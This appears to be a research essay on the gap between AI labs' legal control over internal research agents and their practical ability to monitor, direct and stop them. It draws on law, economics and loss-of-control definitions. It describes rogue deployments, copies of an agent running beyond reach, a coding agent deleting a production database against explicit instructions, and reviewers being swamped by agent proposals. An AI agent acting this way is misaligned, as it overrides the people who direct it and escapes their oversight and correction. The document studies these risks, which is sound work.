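# Legal and effective control over AI agents that speed up research inside AI labs

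## What are these agents, and what does the law let a lab do with them?

AI labs such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI develop the most capable AI models. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools, then carries out many steps without a person approving each one. Labs sell agents to customers, but they also run large numbers of them internally, and much of that work goes into building the next AI models. A lab has de jure control over these agents, meaning the legal right to direct, change, restrict and stop them. Effective control is the practical ability to know what an agent does, determine what it does next, and stop it in time. A lab can have complete legal control over its agents but much less effective control.

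### How a lab puts agents to work on its own research

Every agent runs on a model, which is in large part a very long list of numbers called weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain in lay terms that a file of weights might specify that a certain table of numbers in the model's third layer begins 0.1, 1.2, and so on, through billions of values. A training program adjusts these values step by step as it processes vast amounts of data. The developers choose the data and the method, which gives them considerable influence over how the finished model behaves, but they do not write the individual numbers as a programmer writes lines of code.

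Since the weights are a file, a lab can load them onto as many computers as it can pay for, and each loaded copy runs on its own. One copy may look for a bug while another writes test problems, mostly because somebody gave them different instructions. Each copy gets a task, some tools (such as a terminal for running code or a search engine) and permissions, meaning the computing power, data, accounts and tools it can use without asking. A copy that can only read the company's code can at worst give bad advice about it, but a copy with the same weights that can also change the code and start training jobs can do damage directly.

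In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) sort an agent's permissions into access, write and execute. Access permission lets an agent read the company's code or use its computing clusters. Write permission lets it produce new material, such as code for training a future model. Execute permission lets it put that material into effect, for instance by merging its own code into the company's codebase or setting other agents to work. They admit that the division is imprecise. More importantly, they argue that an agent might hold such permissions over its own weights, training and oversight mechanisms, or over those of its successor, unless the lab sets limits beforehand.

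In April 2025, outsiders had almost no evidence of what agents could access inside a lab. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, provides some. It describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. The engineer set the goal but left the method to Claude. Agents at the company also delegate hours of work to other agents, so the person who set a goal may never have seen the instructions that most of the agents are following.

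Anthropic chose that anecdote about its own product, but there is also evidence of the general practice from outside the company. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop of lab staff, academics and officials. A key finding was that labs already use their own best models to help build better ones. One lab employee there described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. In a case like this, the software that AI systems write for the lab becomes part of what the next model learns from.

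A lab's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before or without public release, is usually called internal deployment. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. A system used internally may lack the safeguards of the released version. For example, researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, so labs don't release them to the public.

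Here, an AI system is aligned when it pursues the aims its developers intended, and misaligned when it pursues others. Toner and colleagues mention that unwanted goals might emerge by accident during training, or that a malicious person might cultivate them on purpose. An agent can make a mistake without being misaligned, for example by misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong dataset. A lab owns a misaligned agent in the same way it owns an aligned one.

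### The parts of legal control

A lab's legal control over its agents comes from a set of fairly ordinary rights over files, machines and people, not from a single legal title. Most of these rights are much older than AI.

The lab possesses the file containing the model's weights, and on its own machines it may copy, alter or delete that file. To stop other people from using the weights, it needs rights in the information itself, which the law protects less completely. No single intellectual property right covers an AI system in the United States, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. Copyright can cover code that people wrote, patents can cover eligible methods, and trade secret law covers weights, datasets and prompts.

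Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover the weights, though they do not present this as settled law. The US Copyright Office asks whether a human exercised creative control over a work and formed its expressive elements. It treats someone who merely prompts a model like a client who instructs a commissioned artist, so it does not consider that person the author of the output. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer who picks training data and lets an algorithm set billions of values is at least as far removed from the result. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look purely functional. One could object that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written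 original.

Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that, under the federal statute, a trade secret is information that has independent economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner is whoever holds rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024) points out that this definition requires no human creator. This helps a lab whose agents write a growing part of its code, because work that a model produces entirely by itself probably has no author for copyright purposes, but the lab can still own it as a trade secret.

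If a model's weights leak and become generally known, the lab's trade secret rights in them weaken or disappear. A lab that never took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret may have had no such rights at all. This part of legal control therefore depends on some practical control. However, a lab can shut down a program on its own server without relying on copyright or trade secret rights, which it needs against people such as a departing employee or a rival with a copied file.

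Agents also need computers, and Toner and colleagues count buying or renting hardware as an ordinary part of AI research. If the lab owns the machines, it can switch them off as their owner. If it rents them, its right to start and stop jobs depends on the terms of its contract with the company that runs the data centre. That company also has rights in the machines, so it may be able to cut the agents off too. This could help if the lab fails to act, but could cause problems if the lab and the company disagree.

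Finally, a lab has authority over its people. The board of directors appoints officers, such as the chief executive. The officers direct managers, and the managers direct the engineers who write an agent's instructions. Employment contracts require staff to follow lawful instructions about the company's systems, and an employee who refuses can lose access to those systems or lose their job. An engineer who gives an agent a task does so with authority passed down from the board.

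The chain of legal duty ends with the engineer. The chief executive has an enforceable duty to obey if the board orders him to halt a project, but an agent has no legal duty to obey the engineer. Whether it halts when she orders it to depends on its training, software and permissions. If it has started twenty other agents in the meantime, they are also legally company software rather than junior staff.

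### Why the agent is not a party

An agent cannot owe duties because it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person: natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. A river in New Zealand and temples in India also have legal personality. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could extend it to AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

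Much of his argument concerns the comparison with companies that supporters of legal personality for AI often make. A company is a group of people, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to some of them, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose workings even its makers may not understand. If the system were a legal person, its makers could tell an injured party to sue it, and it would own nothing. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) repeats earlier critics' term for this danger, "responsibility laundering".

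Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, as well as in bodies of water, weather and plants. Tennessee followed in April 2026. The definition of "person" in its code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and any type of machine, according to *HB 849*, a page on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures with enacted or proposed laws that deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. It criticises such laws as premature and too categorical, but does not dispute that agents lack legal personality today.

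If an agent is not a person, the law has to treat it as some kind of thing, but it is unclear which kind. Courts are unsure whether AI models count as products, according to *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants them to count. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) predicts convoluted rulings as courts apply the law of objects to systems that act unpredictably and without supervision. That seems a fair worry about lawsuits, but the classification makes little difference to a lab's right to direct its own agents, because the company owns them whichever kind of thing they are. Chesterman writes that when an algorithm errs, the law treats it as an extension of whoever uses it, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

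The harder cases are agents without an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that raises its own funds, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. This is a proposal, not existing law, and it isn't needed for a lab's internal agents, which have an obvious owner.

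Legal control over agents is a relationship between people and companies, to which the agents are not parties. A horse that throws its owner and bolts still belongs to that owner. Likewise, an agent gains no legal rights by ignoring an instruction or copying itself to a machine it isn't supposed to use. Legal control changes when people sell a company, replace its board or obtain a court order. An agent's disobedience alone cannot change it, however extreme, so a lab's continued legal control is no evidence that its agents are doing what it wants.

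### Since Monday

Suppose that on Monday an engineer asks a group of agents to make training the lab's next model cheaper. She gives them access to the cluster and permission to start more agents. They divide up the work, start several dozen more copies, and change the training code hundreds of times, while an automated reviewer approves the changes. By Thursday the engineer has moved on to something else. The lab owns every copy and has the legal right to stop any of them, but nobody there knows what the group has done since Monday. The work may be excellent, but if it isn't, nobody knows that there is a reason to stop the agents or which changes to undo.

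These agents started with permission, so the case is milder than what the evaluation organisation METR calls a rogue deployment. METR uses that term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concluded that agents inside those labs plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust.

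A large speed-up in research makes the imagined case more likely because, as Toner and colleagues argue, agents do more of the work, and people can readily follow less of what the agents produce and have less time to review it. Competition also makes it more likely, because a lab that pauses to find out what happened on Monday may fall behind one that does not.

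## What is control, apart from the legal right to it?

By Thursday, the lab in the last example could still stop its agents, but nobody there knew whether they should. Effective control includes being able to stop agents, knowing whether to, and several other abilities, so asking about particular abilities is more useful than asking whether a lab "has control". Five abilities, each of which a lab can test separately, seem to matter most: knowing what the agents do, setting their direction, approving or refusing their proposals, stopping them in time, and correcting or replacing them.

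### Five abilities that a lab can test

A lab knows what its agents do if the people responsible for them can accurately describe it. To test this, the lab could pick a few agents at random, ask those people what the agents did last week and why, and compare the answers with the record. It could also plant known faults in the agents' work and count how many the staff find. The lab has the right to read any line of a complete log, but a log with millions of lines is little use unless someone reads and understands it.

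Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. Where no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a lab's monitoring covers 90% of what its agents do and catches half of the failures there, and staff fix 80% of the failures it catches. The lab then fixes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of all failures. Extending the monitoring to everything would raise this only to 40%, so the lab would do better to improve detection. But the measure gives every failure the same weight, so a lab could score well by catching many trivial ones.

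Giving agents an instruction isn't enough to set the direction of their work. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that sorted photos of wolves from photos of huskies very well. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Agents told to make training cheaper might similarly cut costs in a way that damages the next model in some respect nobody measures. One test of whether the lab sets the direction is to change the goal halfway, for instance by telling the agents that reliability now matters more than cost. The lab can then check whether the work changes, including the work of agents that other agents started.

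A lab can also lose this ability even if its agents follow every instruction. For example, managers might still choose every research goal, but from a list that agents drew up, using the agents' estimates of what each project would achieve. The agents would then have settled most of what the decision depends on before the managers made it.

The obvious evidence of whether approval gives a lab control is how often reviewers refuse a proposal. If they refuse none out of ten thousand, either the proposals are excellent or the reviewers aren't reading them. The lab can find out which by asking someone else to study a random sample at length. It should also check that refused changes aren't later made through a route that has no reviewer. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully review code changes in complex systems as they happen, because even the developers often don't understand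 what a change will do. Automated tests can still help, but there is only "a veneer of human oversight" if a person merely approves what the software has already decided.

To stop its agents in time, a lab has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. If an alarm takes ten minutes to go off, an engineer needs an hour to understand it, and shutting down the right jobs takes another five minutes, the lab can prevent harm that takes a day to develop but not harm that takes half an hour. An unannounced drill would measure these times and show whether staff can find all the agents concerned, including copies that other agents started, and whether the person on duty is willing to interrupt very expensive work.

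Where people are too slow to supervise a system, engineers can set limits beforehand. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injector, which no driver could supervise moment by moment. This works because engineers know exactly what an injector should do. It is much harder to write down in advance everything a research agent may and may not do.

After stopping its agents, a lab still has to deal with what they have done. It can restore last week's code from a backup, but it may struggle to remove an agent's mistake from a model that has since trained on data the agent wrote. The lab could test whether it can correct its agents' work by undoing a week of changes and seeing what breaks, and whether it can replace the agents by running a project without them for a while. Switching to another model may not help if both models have the same fault.

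*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that people can lose skills after long reliance on AI, and that organisations may cut staff because they wrongly believe AI can replace them. A lab in this position would have the right to switch off every agent it owns, but might be unable to continue its research without them.

A lab may be good at some of these things and bad at others. For example, it may be able to stop all its agents at once but know too little to stop only the ones causing trouble. It would then probably hesitate to stop them, because doing so would also halt a lot of useful work. Most of the other abilities also depend on knowledge, and economists have modeled how a boss who lacks knowledge loses control to a subordinate who has it.

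### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, often have limited control over their board. The board may defer to the top executives, who approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Each group could overrule the one below it but usually knows less. Aghion and Tirole take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy without owning any of it.

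Their model has a principal and an agent, called here the boss and the subordinate to avoid confusion with AI agents. The two can carry out one project or none. There are at least three projects, which look identical at first, and some are bad enough that neither person would want to choose blindly. The boss studies the projects and has probability E of learning what each is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate studies them too, and succeeds with probability e.

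If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her, whatever the subordinate thinks. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she doesn't know enough to pick a better one. If neither is informed, they do nothing and get nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e, although the boss could overrule him at any time.

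The cost to the boss depends on how far their preferences agree. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. If they don't, the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to her. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, she can expect

EB + (1−E)eαB.

Suppose B is 100 and e is 0.8. If the boss is informed half the time and α is 0.9, she can expect 50 from her own choices and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 36 from her subordinate's, or 86 in total. The table shows what happens if she is informed only one time in a hundred.

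| | E = 0.5 | E = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's real authority | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Boss's expected value if α = 0.9 | 86 | about 72 |
| Boss's expected value if α = 0.2 | 58 | about 17 |

The boss has the same formal authority in both columns. Losing most of her real authority leaves her about 14 worse off if the subordinate mostly wants what she wants, and about 41 worse off if he mostly doesn't. So a lab that can no longer check its agents' proposals may do quite well if the agents are aligned, and very badly if they aren't.

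α also affects how much a boss will check. Each extra percentage point of E is worth (1−αe)B/100 to her, which is 0.28 if α is 0.9 and 0.84 if α is 0.2. If a lab believes that α is 0.9 when it is 0.2, it will value checking at a third of its true worth. The model assumes that the boss knows α, but a lab has to estimate it. A lab that checks less gets less evidence that its estimate is wrong.

Aghion and Tirole give several reasons why E might fall. One is overload, since a boss with more subordinates has less attention for each of them. Another is urgency, which they study in a version of the model where the boss can only start checking once she has a proposal, and delay reduces her profit. She gives up checking and approves sooner if the product will soon be obsolete, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking at all. Both reasons seem to apply to a lab that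 adds agents every month while a rival is close behind.

Human subordinates try harder when the boss interferes less, because they are more likely to get their way. This raises e and partly makes up for the boss's loss of control. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when the boss is somewhat overloaded, since a busy boss can't stifle initiative. It isn't clear that this carries over to AI agents. If an agent works equally hard whether or not anyone checks its proposals, e stays at 0.8, as it does in the table, and the lab loses control without gaining any initiative.

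The engineer in the earlier example didn't ask her agents to wait for approval. This is closer to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts work and the boss can stop it later at a cost. If undoing a project costs 30, the boss will leave it alone unless the alternative is worth at least 30 more. When agents quickly build on a change, undoing it costs more, so a lab might knowingly keep changes it would have refused at the start.

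The model above assumes that a proposal that doesn't suit the boss is worth nothing but does no harm, which leaves out some of what worries people most about misaligned agents. If such a proposal is instead worth −50 to her, and α is 0.2, an unchecked proposal is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 on average. A boss who is informed one time in a hundred and keeps accepting proposals can expect to lose about 15. She would do better to refuse everything she hasn't checked, but she could then expect to gain only 1. Her formal authority can still protect her from harm, but only if she gives up nearly all of the work.

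With these numbers, she should accept unchecked proposals only if α is above one third, so she needs some idea of what α is. Aghion and Tirole mention that if one of the possible projects is harmful, an uninformed boss can instead insist on evidence that the proposal isn't for that project. This helps only if the subordinate can supply evidence she can verify.

The model also leaves out false reports. A subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, and nobody forges evidence. Nobody disobeys either. When the boss overrules a proposal, the subordinate drops it. The model is therefore useful for studying knowledge and approval, but it assumes that the boss can stop what she has refused. I think of it as a best case for a lab with misaligned agents, since even honest and obedient subordinates end up making most of the decisions.

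### Control without a title

Company law has long dealt with a similar gap between title and influence. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a director is anyone who occupies the position, whatever the company calls them. Someone who does a director's job without a valid appointment is a de facto director. A shadow director, who typically stays in the background, is someone whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. The Act makes an exception for professional advice, so a solicitor doesn't become a shadow director just because the board takes her advice.

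A court decides whether someone is a shadow director by looking at what the board usually does, not at who holds the title. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that the board need not be subservient to the shadow director, and that advice can count as well as orders. Courts usually identify shadow directors to hold them to account. Directors' general duties apply to shadow directors as far as they can, and a shadow director of an insolvent company may have to contribute to its debts.

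An agent can't be a shadow director, because it isn't a person. If a lab's board became accustomed to following an agent's recommendations, the agent could have the same influence as a shadow director, but nobody new would be legally responsible. The appointed directors would keep their duties. The precedent is still a useful guide to evidence, because it points to whether a board habitually follows someone, and not only to particular decisions.

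Aghion and Tirole suggest similar evidence for firms: how often bosses overrule subordinates, whom the decisions benefit, and whom other people in the organisation try to win over. Counting refusals can miss proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled.

### Three accounts of being in control

Writers on AI governance disagree about what control is, partly because they want the concept for different purposes. Manheim and Homewood want regulators to stop using "control" and "oversight" as synonyms. They use "control" for operational measures, such as limits on an agent's permissions, that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight, such as an inquiry into an accident, happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. Oversight can prevent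 a failure only if it leads somebody to use a control.

Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood imagine a production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector is part of the system's control if she and the line are one system, but she oversees the line if they are separate. The same goes for an automated reviewer that approves agents' code. A lab could therefore describe one reviewer as a control in one document and as independent oversight in another, and so appear to have two safeguards. Manheim and Homewood want developers to state which risk each measure addresses and how it could fail. They don't measure how well any lab does this, and they warn that for many future autonomous systems neither control nor oversight may be sufficient.

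Chin and colleagues start from what people want to achieve. For them, being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable, but not bound to happen anyway, and then to reach them reliably. This takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety;
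- subordinate goals that fit the higher ones well enough.

A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year has a feedback loop, but it measures too rarely to keep a room comfortable. An engineer who checks on her agents on Monday and not again until Thursday may also be checking too rarely to control them.

On this account, someone always holds control, at a particular level. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep, and a lab can likewise control its research without following every agent. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence. Agents could similarly overwhelm a lab's reviewers by producing more proposals than the reviewers can read, even if every agent is trying to help.

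This account's breadth is also its main weakness here. A lab that runs out of money also fails to reach its goals, but it would be odd to blame its agents for that. The account also makes it hard to judge control from results, because Chin and colleagues don't count success by chance. To know whether the lab was in control between Monday and Thursday, we would have to know how the same arrangement performs over many weeks.

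The idea of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven analyze, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to keep a human "in the loop". A person in the loop may have very little control, for example if their task is to press a button whenever a light goes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that involving a person does not guarantee meaningful control if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

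Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Its behaviour must be such that it would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different, so happening to do the right thing isn't enough. The wolf classifier fails for this reason. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking concerns how well a machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. This is more abstract than the causal connection between controller and machine that engineers usually mean by control.

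The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes a wording that requires this person to have a proper moral understanding of the system. The person need not be paying attention when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the crash to the earlier decision to drink. Likewise, an engineer who is asleep when her agents break something may satisfy the condition if she understood, when she gave them their permissions, what they might do.

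One difficulty is that the relevant reasons may be those of the system's designers or of legislators, rather than those of the person using it. Agents that save money by skipping safety tests may track the reasons of a manager in a hurry, but not those of the board. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons count, and that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. This leaves open whose reasons a lab's agents should track, which is a question about the lab's people rather than its technology.

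### Degrees of losing control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions of loss of control and finds that they conflict. It concentrates on two that emerged from wide consultation. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU code, because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent, but not under the report's definition, because people easily regained control.

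They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. This report separates bounded from strict by containment alone, so loss of control is strict if people can no longer contain it.

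Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion. They based this on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, all far above the limit.

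The categories are therefore rather coarse for use inside a lab. A broken test and a ruined training run that cost $500 million could both count as deviations. Stix and colleagues also want to rank scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so readers of the resulting graph can't tell a terrible but brief harm from a mild one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be a perfect proxy and that their boundaries aren't exact.

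The next table applies the four accounts to three cases. Stix and colleagues discuss the database case, and the other two are hypothetical. The entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Manheim and Homewood | Chin and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do good work for three days while nobody watches | Monday's limits are control; Thursday's review is oversight | The lab is in control if the arrangement is reliable, but not if it was lucky | Depends on whether the agents would have responded to different reasons, and whether anyone understood them on Monday | No harm, so no loss of control |
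| An agent wipes a database against instructions, and people soon regain control | Control failed; repairing the damage is oversight | The company lost control of a low-level goal but may have kept its higher ones | Tracking failed; tracing may still hold | A deviation |
| Copies of an agent run outside the lab, so far harmlessly, and nobody can remove them | Control failed, and oversight can't repair the failure | Depends on which of the lab's goals the copies obstruct | Tracking fails, because the copies don't respond to anyone's reasons for stopping them | Fits no category well: little harm, but no containment |

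The harmless copies show most clearly why the choice of definition matters. A government planning for emergencies can reasonably sort events by the damage they do, but this is less helpful to a lab that wants to know whether it could stop its agents. The copies are already a strict loss of control by the containment test, even though they have done no damage.

A long period without incidents is weak evidence that a lab controls its agents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the Missing Boundary study, which defined loss of control as any observable effect outside the agent's limits, however small the damage. Across 1,800 runs, the researchers varied the pressure to reach a goal, the state of the constraints and the opportunity to do something unsafe. The effect appeared only when constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity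 it could act on, and it disappeared when the researchers restored the constraint. If a lab's agents behave similarly, a month without incidents may mean that the constraints are sound, or only that no opportunity came up while they were weak.

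## How far do agents already speed up AI research?

A lab whose agents do a tenth of its research could probably lose track of them for three days without much harm, but the same lapse would be much more serious if they did most of it. Labs now publish many figures on agents' contribution to research, but these measure at least four different things: how much of the code agents write, how much work they do, how fast they finish particular tasks, and how fast research as a whole advances. Only the last shows how soon a lab will have more capable models. The best public estimate of it comes from METR, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period up to October 2025.

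### Code, work, tasks and progress

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited. Anthropic admits that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality. Faster coding also shortens only part of a research project. If programming takes up 30% of the project's time and agents cut that to zero, the project still takes 70% as long as before.

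OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures the amount of work instead. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent workday is eight hours of running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this total covers many agents running at once, including those that other agents started, so no single agent did three days of research in a day. The total counts running time whether or not it produces anything useful.

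By October, the total had grown to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to OpenAI's figures in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, so this is about eight agent workdays per working day for someone who works five days a week. The October figure isn't directly comparable with the August figure, which uses human workdays.

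The speed of single tasks can also mislead. Claude's quick fix for the crashing training jobs is one case, and nobody knows how typical it was. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Tom's Hardware reports that the result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These figures measure the speed of the finished code, not of the agent, and they don't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

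The relevant number for research as a whole is the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster research advances with agents than without them. People often confuse this with a gain in labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. This needn't make research five times faster, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

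Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar definition to a claimed fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up for staff who could do all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, four times as fast. According to the post, a gain of this size is very unlikely. Employees who say they work four times faster may be thinking mainly of the tasks they now give to agents.

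### How much of the research agents lead

In June 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI rates how much of each task current AI systems automate, from automation level 0 (AL0), where people do the whole task without AI, to AL5, where AI does all of it without people. Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt and invites corrections.

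Anthropic has used such levels to estimate how much of its own AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise it (AL4). The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic had its own models do the rating, so the result would be inflated if they tend to overrate the work of models like themselves. The share also doesn't measure speed or importance. If Claude monitors a thousand routine experiments while people choose which model to train, it may lead a large share of the work but have little influence over the direction of the research.

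OpenAI's September post is consistent with this. It sorts the text that agents produce into Epoch AI's categories, and reports that every category grew between January and August but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Measuring by volume of text may understate the agents' part in planning, since a recommendation to drop a project takes one sentence and the project's code takes thousands of lines.

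### What agents finish without help

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of real research tasks from their records. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The September figures leave out cases in which the classifier was unsure. In those figures, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

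A second post under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If researchers stopped giving agents tasks that the agents were likely to fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve.

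An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can save a lot of time or very little, depending on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose each task takes a researcher three hours, and she does it herself whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, she spends about two hours per task on average, a speed-up of 1.5. If checking takes an hour, she spends 2.6 hours and the speed-up is only 1.15. These figures count only her own time, so running the agent faster wouldn't change them.

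OpenAI's staff value the agents. The company asked them how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40%. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents. Nobody had to give anything up, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of a particular speed-up.

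Most of the important ideas still came from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. The researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

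In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Naam argues against forecasts of very rapid progress by comparing these figures with forecasts that rely on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, beyond which an AI system's success rate falls below a given level. For a success rate of 80%, extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

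Naam's article also addresses objections, including that some real tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. I would add that an 80% horizon is a strict test for a tool whose mistakes people can catch. His comparison is strong evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do unsupervised, but weaker evidence about the speed-up factor, because people can gain a lot from agents that often fail if the failures are easy to spot.

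### METR's assessment of Anthropic

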